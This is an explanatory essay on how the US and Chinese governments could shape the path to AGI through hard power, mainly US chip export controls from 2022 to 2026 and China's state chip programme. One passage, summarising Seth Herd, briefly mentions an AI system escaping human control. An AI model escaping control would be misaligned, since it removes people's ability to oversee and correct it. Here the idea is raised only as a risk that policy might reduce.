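# How the US and Chinese governments, late to frontier AI but strong in hard power, could shape the path to AGI

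## Who builds frontier AI, and what the two governments can command

Private companies build the most capable AI systems. The leaders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. Chinese companies, of which DeepSeek and Alibaba are the best known, are some distance behind. Neither government runs a laboratory that trains comparable models, but both have powers that no company has. They can forbid a sale, classify a discovery, refuse a grid connection, tap a rival's communications and, as a last resort, use armed force. Between 2022 and 2026, Washington and Beijing used several of these powers on AI, and analysts urged them to use others. Eight such cases are the evidence on how far a government that came late to AI can use these powers to alter the path towards AGI.

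### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, let each contributor choose a definition when they commissioned the papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Most contributors had in mind a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range of subjects and with some autonomy. An official who wanted to regulate "AGI" would have to decide how capable, general and autonomous a system must be to count, and researchers disagree about that.

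A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label to newer ones within months. Hard power is the ability to compel others through law, force, money or control of supplies, whereas soft power works by persuading or attracting them.

Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and the capacity of a data centre in operations per second. A frontier model also needs data and good ideas about training, but compute is the easiest ingredient for a government to control. Only a few firms can make the best chips, customs officers can stop shipments at a port, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips and the electricity to run them. Ideas are harder to control because people can share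 them in a conversation or a published paper and still have them afterwards.

Governments and industry bodies count AI computing capacity, which they could not do for ideas about how to train a model. At the end of September 2026, China had 2,592 exaflops of it (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), 146% more than a year earlier, and 52 computing centres with over 10,000 AI chips each. *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа, relays these Chinese figures from a computing conference in Hunan.

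An inspector who counts chips learns how much a country could do but rather little about what it is doing. This is because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two of the contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, point out. Nuclear technology, by contrast, occupies a narrow niche and has infrastructure that outsiders can observe. The chips also don't have to be in one place. *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, from Ginger River Review, reports that the Chinese network scientist Liu Yunjie cites tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98% as efficient as training at a single site. That is Liu's own account, in an article that argues for building such a network, and the result may not carry over to the largest training runs. If it does, inspectors will be able to infer less from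 the size of a building about what goes on inside.

### Private money and public money

"Late entry" means that a government became seriously involved in frontier AI only after private companies had built the leading models, teams and data centres. With earlier strategic technologies, governments were involved from the start. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. Private firms worked as contractors, and the government owned the plants and the product. A state programme also developed China's bomb, first tested in 1964. The internet grew from a network that the US Defense Department's research agency funded in the 1960s, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* lists it among the breakthroughs that followed from federal support.

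The US government came late to frontier AI, but it has long funded AI research. Brian Stone, acting director of the National Science Foundation, credits his agency with "sustaining AI research for decades".

The largest technology companies' budgets show how late the two governments are. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to make between $720 billion and $740 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to the industry commentator Fitzgerald's (2026) count in *Follow the CAPEX*. Amazon's share is about $220 billion and Microsoft's about $170 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same two figures from the companies' own statements. In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. But the count covers only four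 companies, and their spending also supports OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because both rent much of their computing from companies on the list.

For fiscal year 2026, the White House asked Congress for $2.8 billion for AI research across all agencies in the federal computing research programme, according to the programme's annual report, NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The four companies spent that much about every thirty hours in the third quarter. The $2.8 billion includes AI work that agencies book under other headings, which NITRD has counted since the 2020 budget request. The dedicated AI line alone would fall from an estimated $2.36 billion in 2025 to a proposed $1.83 billion. SCSP (2024), a Washington policy group, had already noted that federal spending was far below the $32 billion that a national commission called for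 in 2021.

The ratio of roughly 260 to 1 somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because it compares research grants with data centres. The Congressional Research Service puts the administration's 2026 request for all federal research and development, including weapons and medicine, at $181.4 billion, about a quarter of what the four companies plan to invest. Washington doesn't claim to be competing with them, and NITRD describes federal AI research as a deliberate complement to industry's.

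The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to science, is the largest civilian programme of this kind. In July 2026 the White House, in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), listed contributions from more than 15 agencies and promised work "at a scale no one else on the planet can match". Five billion dollars is a little over two days of the four companies' third-quarter spending. According to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026), the programme had no defined budget when it began, and its money comes out of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies while total federal science funding is due to fall. For 2027 the White House has also proposed $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a 10% cut in research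 outside defence, according to Buntz's *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (2026).

The Chinese state puts in more money, but the total is harder to calculate because local governments and companies pay into many nominally state funds. The oldest of the large funds, the "Big Fund" for semiconductors, raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in its second and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in its third, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Part of the third phase went into a national AI fund of about $8 billion, which The Star described in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025). Another state venture fund is meant to raise $138 billion over 20 years from local governments and private firms, according to GZERO Media's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. Virata (2026)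 reported in *China plans $295B AI data center buildout* on a plan for about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) of state-backed AI infrastructure, which is not comparable to money already spent.

Chinese companies cannot match their American counterparts' investment either. *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Bamboo Works, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Capital Group that large Chinese technology companies will make $118 billion of capital investments in 2026, and large American ones (a wider group than Fitzgerald's four) $791 billion. If Beijing carried out the infrastructure plan in full, it would add the equivalent of two and a half years of the Chinese companies' investment at that rate. Public money could therefore change total investment substantially in China, while doing the same in the United States would take a programme many times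 larger than any that now exists.

### What a late state lacks, and what it holds

A government could match AI companies' money more easily than their staff, models and experience. To train its own frontier model, it would have to hire researchers away from companies that pay them far more than a civil servant earns, and it would start without a model to build on. It would also lack practical knowledge of how to keep a training run going for months across tens of thousands of chips, some of which fail every day, and how to find out what a finished model can do before release. Engineers learn most of this on the job, and little of it is published.

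Both governments can, however, compel companies to help them. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill government orders first, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. Secrecy law can reach further, as when the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear weapon designs secret as soon as they were conceived, no matter who conceived them. No such law covers AI, although US export law already applies to technical knowledge as well as goods.

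Data centres need land and electricity, and officials control permits that the companies want. Beijing has designated eight national computing hubs, and in October 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines for joining them in a single network. According to Ginger River Review, Xi Jinping visited one of the hubs a week later and praised its growth, but also warned against disorderly expansion, so Beijing can use its authority to encourage or restrain expansion. Washington can open federal land and speed up federal permits, but states and utilities decide much of the rest.

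A government can be a very large customer for technology it recognises as a weapon. *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare office, which had received $225.9 million the year before. Most of the requested money depends on a separate budget bill, according to Breaking Defense (2026), and it would buy drones and the software to run them rather than a frontier model. Intelligence services can watch foreign laboratories and help guard domestic ones. The last option is armed force, which no government has so far used to stop an AI project.

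A government can gain influence over AI companies without owning them outright. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalisation usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, control over who gets compute, and vetoes on security grounds, rather than a seizure. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake in the company. The companies may come to want such a partner. Fitzgerald estimates that the four large investors had $62 billion of free cash flow (cash left over after investment) in the year to September 2026, 70% less than a year earlier. Kalash also warns that a government that owns shares in a company and buys its products has reasons to regulate it leniently.

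### Will governments take control, and in time?

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), argued in 2025 that governments will want control of AGI once they see it as a source of power. AGI could invent new technologies, including weapons, faster than people can. If it could also improve itself, the first country to have it might gain a lasting lead and dictate terms to the others. States have moved quickly on technologies with far smaller stakes. Evidence of what AI can do will build up before AGI arrives, and Herd expects national security officials to notice before elected politicians do.

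A government can begin to control AI laboratories without passing a new law. In Herd's illustration, a few officials visit each leading laboratory and ask, politely and off the record, to follow its progress. The laboratory agrees because its leaders know that existing laws on exports and military technology could cause it serious trouble. The officials can ask for more as AGI comes closer.

The precedents Herd cites are mixed. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a great deal and missile technology somewhat, but failed to contain cryptography. This is probably because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, while cryptography is mathematics, which anyone can copy. AGI resembles both, since training a frontier model takes an enormous stock of chips but the finished model is a file that can be copied.

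Herd leaves open whether governments will act soon enough to limit the number of AGI projects, and whether it would be good if they did. Fewer projects would mean fewer chances for someone to release a system that escapes human control, or to use an obedient one for conquest. The US and China might also find a common interest in keeping AGI from everyone else, as the US and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. But government intervention could also create serious risks. Competition between companies would become competition between states with a history of distrust, each tempted to skip precautions, and whoever controlled one of the few remaining projects would hold a dangerous amount of power.

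James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation, so even a state far ahead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, argues that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a false belief that a rival is about to win could still be enough to start a war. The contributors also disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in a long period before AGI when each side guesses at the other's progress, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks the pace itself leads companies and countries to cut corners. Brundage has the better evidence, because companies are already visibly cutting corners, whereas there has not yet been a race between rival states that is both fast and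 open.

The main doubt about Herd's prediction is whether governments are competent enough. They may not understand what AGI is until it exists, or they may understand in time but act clumsily, for instance by seizing a company whose best researchers then resign. Herd, who claims no expertise in government, concedes that outright nationalisation would be too slow and awkward if AGI is near, and that officials would have to believe in the danger before they used the laws they have. The American budget gives this doubt some support. In 2026 the administration asked for about 240 times more money for autonomous warfare, but in the request for that year it asked for less for the dedicated AI research line. Officials know what drones are for, but a general-purpose model that writes software and designs experiments fits no existing category of weapon, so their interest in AI as military equipment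 can grow for years without leading to a policy on AGI.

Judging how these strengths and weaknesses balance out requires evidence from cases as well as argument, and three questions apply to each case. Which power did a government use or consider using? Did it affect a foreign rival, a domestic company or a supplier in a third country? Did AGI development then speed up, slow down or come under different control?

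## US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Washington has used export law on AI more often than any other power. Officials can forbid a sale or require a licence for it, which lets them restrict a foreign rival through its suppliers. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, restricted China's purchases of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. The stated aim was to counter Chinese military modernisation, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. He argued that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough, and that the country should keep as large a lead as possible.

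Neither aim is explicitly about AGI. But military and civilian AI use the same chips, so a rule meant to restrict China's military also limits its whole AI industry.

### Which chips need a licence

The 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The Bureau would normally refuse the licence. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, which had the processing power of its best chips but slower connections. Training splits a model across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections leave the chips idle some of the time, but good engineers can avoid much of this delay. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s.

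The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap in October 2023. The stated purpose of its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) was still to restrict technologies that could modernise China's military, but the Bureau replaced connection speed with two other measures.

Total processing performance (TPP) is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and the multiplication corrects for that. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 in both cases. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a company could replace one large chip with several small ones, each under the TPP limit, and the buyer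 could connect them.

A data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The 2023 rule also set up a grey zone for chips below those thresholds that have a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Companies had to notify the Bureau before selling a chip in the grey zone, and might then have to apply for a licence.

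The table compares three Nvidia chips with these limits and with those from January 2026, which replaced density with memory speed for sales to China. The B200 is from Blackwell, the generation after the H200's. The TPP figures for the H200 and B200 match those in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The other figures come from Nvidia's specifications or are calculated from them, except that the B200's area is approximate.

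| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Memory speed (GB/s) | October 2023 limits | January 2026 limits (TPP under 21,000, memory under 6,500 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Under every limit | Under both |
| H200 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Licence, normally refused | Under both: case-by-case review |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | about 8,000 | Licence, normally refused | Over both: normally refused |

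Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, and the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 32 points below the grey zone. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that the H100, which has the same TPP as the H200, is up to 6.69 times as fast as the H20.

But the H20 has faster memory than the H100. A chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new word or part of a word it generates, so memory often limits the speed more than arithmetic does. The 2023 limits did not cover memory speed, and by 2025 companies were using much more of their computing to run models. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, argued that the H20 was well ahead of anything Chinese manufacturers could produce, especially in memory. He also cited reports that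 Tencent had trained a large model on H20s.

### The reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 chip to China, because of the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it lifted the ban. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted Chinese developers to stay hooked on American technology. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China.

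President Trump went much further in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that the government would collect 25%. The administration argued that if Chinese companies can buy American chips, Huawei has less reason and less money to catch up (Free Malaysia Today, *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China*, 2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had championed this argument.

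The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed as a formal rule in January 2026. The Bureau now considers applications for chips like the H200 case by case instead of presuming a refusal. The limit on total processing performance (TPP) is 21,000, just above the 20,919 of AMD's MI325X, so the Bureau evidently set it to fit the chips it meant to allow. The seller must certify that the export won't delay any American customer's order, and shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, said in the Bureau's announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

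The buyers may have helped shape these conditions. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* cites a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. According to that summary, the Commerce Department shared its draft with Nvidia, Nvidia consulted Alibaba and ByteDance, and the lawyer then presented their views to American officials. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of their changes.

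By May 2026 the Bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to House committee records cited in the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent got all 150,000 chips it wanted. Alibaba got 75,000 of roughly 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Over 30% of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military, although three of them were not on its list when the Bureau approved the sales.

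These numbers are large compared with what China has. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 880,000 of them would provide some 870 exaflops, a third of the 2,592 exaflops that China reported for September 2026. All 3.4 million would have more than doubled the national total. (Both comparisons assume that the Chinese figure also counts 16-bit operations.)

Far fewer chips arrived. None had arrived by May, and in July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or 3% of China's reported capacity. Beijing discouraged purchases for part of this time. In November Nvidia stopped shipping even the chips it had licences for.

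### Why foreign suppliers obey American law

Few of the controlled chips are made in the United States. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's designs. It prints the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. The fast memory beside the processor comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. This concentration makes the controls possible, because Washington needs the cooperation of only a few companies and three or four friendly governments.

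American law applies to these companies through the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that an item made entirely abroad falls under US jurisdiction if its makers used American designs, software or equipment. All advanced chip factories use them. In December 2024 the Bureau extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chip, and told exporters to presume that every foreign chipmaking machine contains one. It also placed controls on high-bandwidth memory. A company that defied the rule could lose its American software and parts, which would cost it more than losing its Chinese customers.

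The allies also have their own controls. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, and part of the Bureau's 2023 package on equipment was meant to match Dutch and Japanese restrictions. Without those machines, Chinese factories can still make AI chips, but fewer and at greater cost. The main weakness is that the allies bear much of the expense of a policy that Washington decides and has itself relaxed several times for Nvidia. Korean memory makers and Dutch and Japanese equipment makers lose sales because of it.

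### Smuggling, stockpiles and rented chips

Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. These estimates rest on court cases, traders' accounts and resale listings, so they can miss a well-hidden operation or count one shipment twice. Chips also reach buyers that the US government has specifically blacklisted. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026.

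Huawei obtained chip parts by deception. In a letter to Lutnick, reported in Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, Moolenaar said the company's recent progress depended on parts that shell companies had bought from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. He said its next chip would be worse because it would have to rely on Chinese factories. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million processor dies for Huawei. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* set out the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make on their customers.

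Chinese companies had enough warning of each new rule to stockpile chips legally. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly A800s, before the rules tightened. Chips stay useful for several years, so such stockpiling delays the effect of the controls.

The largest loophole was renting, which let Chinese companies use chips in data centres abroad that they could not import. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a January 2025 discussion, that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Three gigawatts could power roughly two million H100s. Patel's figure was a spoken estimate, and an unknown part of the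 capacity runs other equipment or serves other customers, but even a fraction of it would exceed the median estimate for smuggling.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, became the best-known case. It has bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), and Chinese companies use its computing remotely. American authorities have investigated since 2024 whether it also smuggled chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says inspections found no evidence of it. Renting out the chips would not have been smuggling, and until November 2026 most lawyers thought it was legal.

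### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Biden administration tried to regulate computing abroad with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which limited chip exports to most of the world. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nothing replaced it for a year and a half except guidance issued in May 2026. Under that guidance, Quartz (2026) reported, Chinese-owned companies outside China also need licences to buy advanced chips.

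The Bureau of Industry and Security says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The limit also covers companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes. A data centre that already provides this much access must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the buyer is American-owned.

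Twelve million TPP is 758 H200s, or five of Nvidia's racks of 72 B200s. Running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, 758 H200s would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly a tenth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The limit is therefore far below what it takes to train a frontier model today. It also affects companies that only want to run models for customers.

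The Bureau relies on chip suppliers to enforce the limit. They must find out who rents from their data-centre customers and who owns those renters. If a customer refuses to say, the law presumes that the supplier knows about a violation, which gives data centres a strong reason to cooperate. But foreign governments may not help. Singapore's police have said they do not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*.

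The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips there. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show users. The operator must report this use, but officials cannot easily tell from the report whether the same chips also train a language model.

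The legal basis is also doubtful, and a company that sues will have a serious argument. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Bureau now interprets its 2023 rule as having always required a licence when a Chinese company was a data centre's main remote user, and it has told violators to report themselves. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau used to say the opposite about cloud computing and had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it this power.

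### The split in the administration

WilmerHale also noticed that the Bureau described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the Commerce Department normally writes export rules. The wording followed months of conflict, which became public in November 2026.

Citing six unnamed sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Trump approved action in May, in August and on 5 November against companies suspected of diverting chips to China, but Commerce did not carry it out. They report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and trade representative Jamieson Greer supported action at the November meeting, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of a trade war. After Trump decided against him, Lutnick offered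 to come back with options. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

On 13 November, Bessent confirmed part of the story on television, saying that four departments and offices had wanted Megaspeed on an export control list for months but that Commerce "has the pen". He added that the president had made it clear that China should get no chips above the H100, as The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports. The president had approved the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, so his own limit is unclear. A week later, with the new rule in force, Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

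The dispute is evidence of how well a government that came late to frontier AI can use its powers. The legal authority existed, the president had reportedly approved its use, and the heads of the Treasury, State, Defense and the trade office agreed, yet one department could still delay the decision for half a year. The delay ended because of a scandal, while AI itself had not changed much. Beijing has noticed the division. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who expects China to try to influence the friendlier members of Trump's team.

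### The gaps in compute and in models

The controls restrict compute directly, so their effect should appear there first. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers found that the United States had about 75% of total performance and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. The survey covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners disclose less than American ones. The previous section's estimates of 2026 investment give a ratio of nearly seven to one. Moolenaar compared 200,000 Huawei processors that a Chinese factory was expected to make in 2025 with more than 14 million AI processors that American companies planned to deploy, a ratio of 70 to one. That comparison counts one Huawei model against every kind of American chip and leaves out the Nvidia chips China bought.

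The United States had more AI computing power than China before 2022, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of the controls. Chinese companies' behaviour is better evidence. They sought so many H200s and MI325Xs that Nvidia and AMD asked for licences to sell more than 3.4 million. They also rented chips abroad and paid smugglers' prices, which they wouldn't have needed to do if they could import chips freely. Some buyers may have inflated their requests because they expected to receive less than they asked for, but it seems safe to conclude that China would have considerably more compute without the controls.

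The gap between models is smaller. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and counts the months a Chinese model takes to match an American model's score. By this method, Chinese models were seven months behind on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. In a separate comparison in late 2025, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models of any kind. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, puts the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. All these methods are limited because developers can train for popular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are, and because the most capable American models may be in use inside a company for months before outsiders can test them.

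CNBC reported in late 2026 that limits on distillation and less access to Nvidia chips could together widen the gap through 2027, and Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom expert, told the state newspaper Global Times that the gap "could persist for quite some time" (*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

The small gap between US and Chinese models cannot settle whether the controls have failed, though critics often cite it as proof, because nobody knows how large the gap would be if China had been free to buy chips. Ideas also spread faster than chips, partly through open-weight models and distillation, so a follower needs less compute than the leader did to match its results. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If compute alone decided the outcome, a laboratory with a fifth of the leader's compute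 would be 12 to 14 months behind. The measured gap of seven months suggests that other factors offset about half of that lag, although a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much one company can put into a single training run.

A benchmark also compares only the best model from each country. Compute determines how many people and companies can use that model, how many experiments its developers can run, and how many AI agents can work at once. If AI systems come to do most of the research on their successors, a country with five times the compute could run five times as many of them, and a small gap could grow large. China could buy H800s until late 2023 and H20s until April 2025. Most of the models in these comparisons come from laboratories that had legally bought chips, so the comparisons reflect the effect of controls with gaps in them.

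### Are the controls worth their cost?

Supporters of the controls want a lead over China for two reasons. Some want the United States to get AGI first and keep rivals from using it for military power. Moolenaar holds that total computing power will remain "the engine of progress", so selling the chips gives away the American advantage. Others want American laboratories to have time to address safety. If Chinese laboratories are a year behind, American ones could delay a dangerous model for six months and still be ahead.

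The safety argument for export controls depends on whether anyone uses the extra lead time. The controls do not require American companies to slow down, and a lead over China does not reduce competition among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are much closer to one another than to any Chinese company. Without a domestic rule or an agreement among the companies, the controls mostly help the US stay ahead. They are still useful for safety because a government that later wanted to pause would find it easier with a one-year lead than with a two-month lead.

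The most common objection to the controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Sacks used this argument to support selling chips to China, and Nvidia adds that China will remain dependent on American technology if it can buy American chips. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, calls this a delusion, because Beijing will build its own industry whatever Washington sells. The record mostly supports Baker. China set up its first large semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, and it discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips even after Washington had allowed the sales. The controls have probably sped up the Chinese effort by giving Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, and analysts quoted by Global Times expect the H200 halt to have the same effect. But China's progress is limited by its access to chipmaking machines and memory,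 which US allies also restrict.

Moolenaar's own proposal is meant to answer the objection. Washington would allow exports of chips slightly better than the best that China can make in quantity, and raise the limit as China improved. Huawei would then lose customers at home, while China would gain little computing power that it could not have produced itself. A moving limit would be a better guide than a fixed one, but officials would need to know accurately what Chinese factories can make, and the disagreement over Huawei's progress in 2025 shows how hard that is.

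Lost revenue was once a strong argument against the controls. China provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. In the quarter to October 2026, H200 sales to China were 2.2% of the company's data-centre revenue, and demand elsewhere was so high that the January rule had to protect American customers from delays. If Nvidia cannot sell a chip to China, it will sell it to another buyer. The controls hurt makers of chipmaking equipment more, because China is one of their largest markets.

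The damage to trust is harder to measure. Beijing threatened countermeasures the day after the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and it has already used its control of rare earths to win concessions. A government that believes its rival wants to keep it permanently behind has less reason to accept limits on its own AI. But two days after the threat, Xi received Trump warmly, and China called for more coordination on AI safety. The controls have not prevented talks, though they may limit what the talks can achieve.

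The reversals have probably done more harm than a consistently strict or lenient policy would have. Chinese companies have learned that they cannot rely on American chips, which gives them good reason to invest in Huawei's. Between bans, they could also buy or rent more of Nvidia's. American policy has encouraged the self-reliance that critics feared and given up part of the lead that supporters wanted.

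## China's state programme for home-made chips and computing power

Beijing is building its own chip industry with public money, pressure on buyers, cheap electricity and a network of companies that Huawei coordinates. It also controls most of the world's supply of certain minerals, which gives it some influence over US chip policy.

### Money, orders and Huawei

Since 2014 the national chip fund has bought minority stakes in chip factories, designers and equipment makers. Six big state banks supplied about a third of the money for its third and largest phase, which began in 2024. The state also exempts factories that make fine enough circuits from corporate income tax for up to ten years.

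Much of this money went to waste. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed company, planned to spend $24 billion on a memory-chip site in Wuhan and similar sums in two other cities, according to MIT Technology Review's *China has never had a real chip industry*. The company defaulted on its debts in 2020 and had to restructure. In 2022, investigators detained several of the chip fund's managers on suspicion of corruption. But the Wuhan factory survived, and its operator, YMTC, is now China's main maker of flash memory.

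A new chip factory also needs customers who will tolerate its early mistakes, and Beijing has used its authority to provide them. Regulators told new data centres that receive any state money to use only Chinese AI chips, according to two Reuters sources cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. The pressure on private companies is less formal. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who runs the semiconductor strategy, warned large AI companies that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources relayed in 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. The same sources say Beijing encourages chip companies to license their manufacturing methods to one another.

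Huawei coordinates the programme, linking companies and state institutes that employ thousands of engineers, according to StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*. It also designs the Ascend series of AI chips, has launched an equipment maker called SiCarrier and is building its own factories. Huawei competes with some of the companies whose work it coordinates, unlike the US Army in the original Manhattan Project.

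### Why a prototype is not a factory

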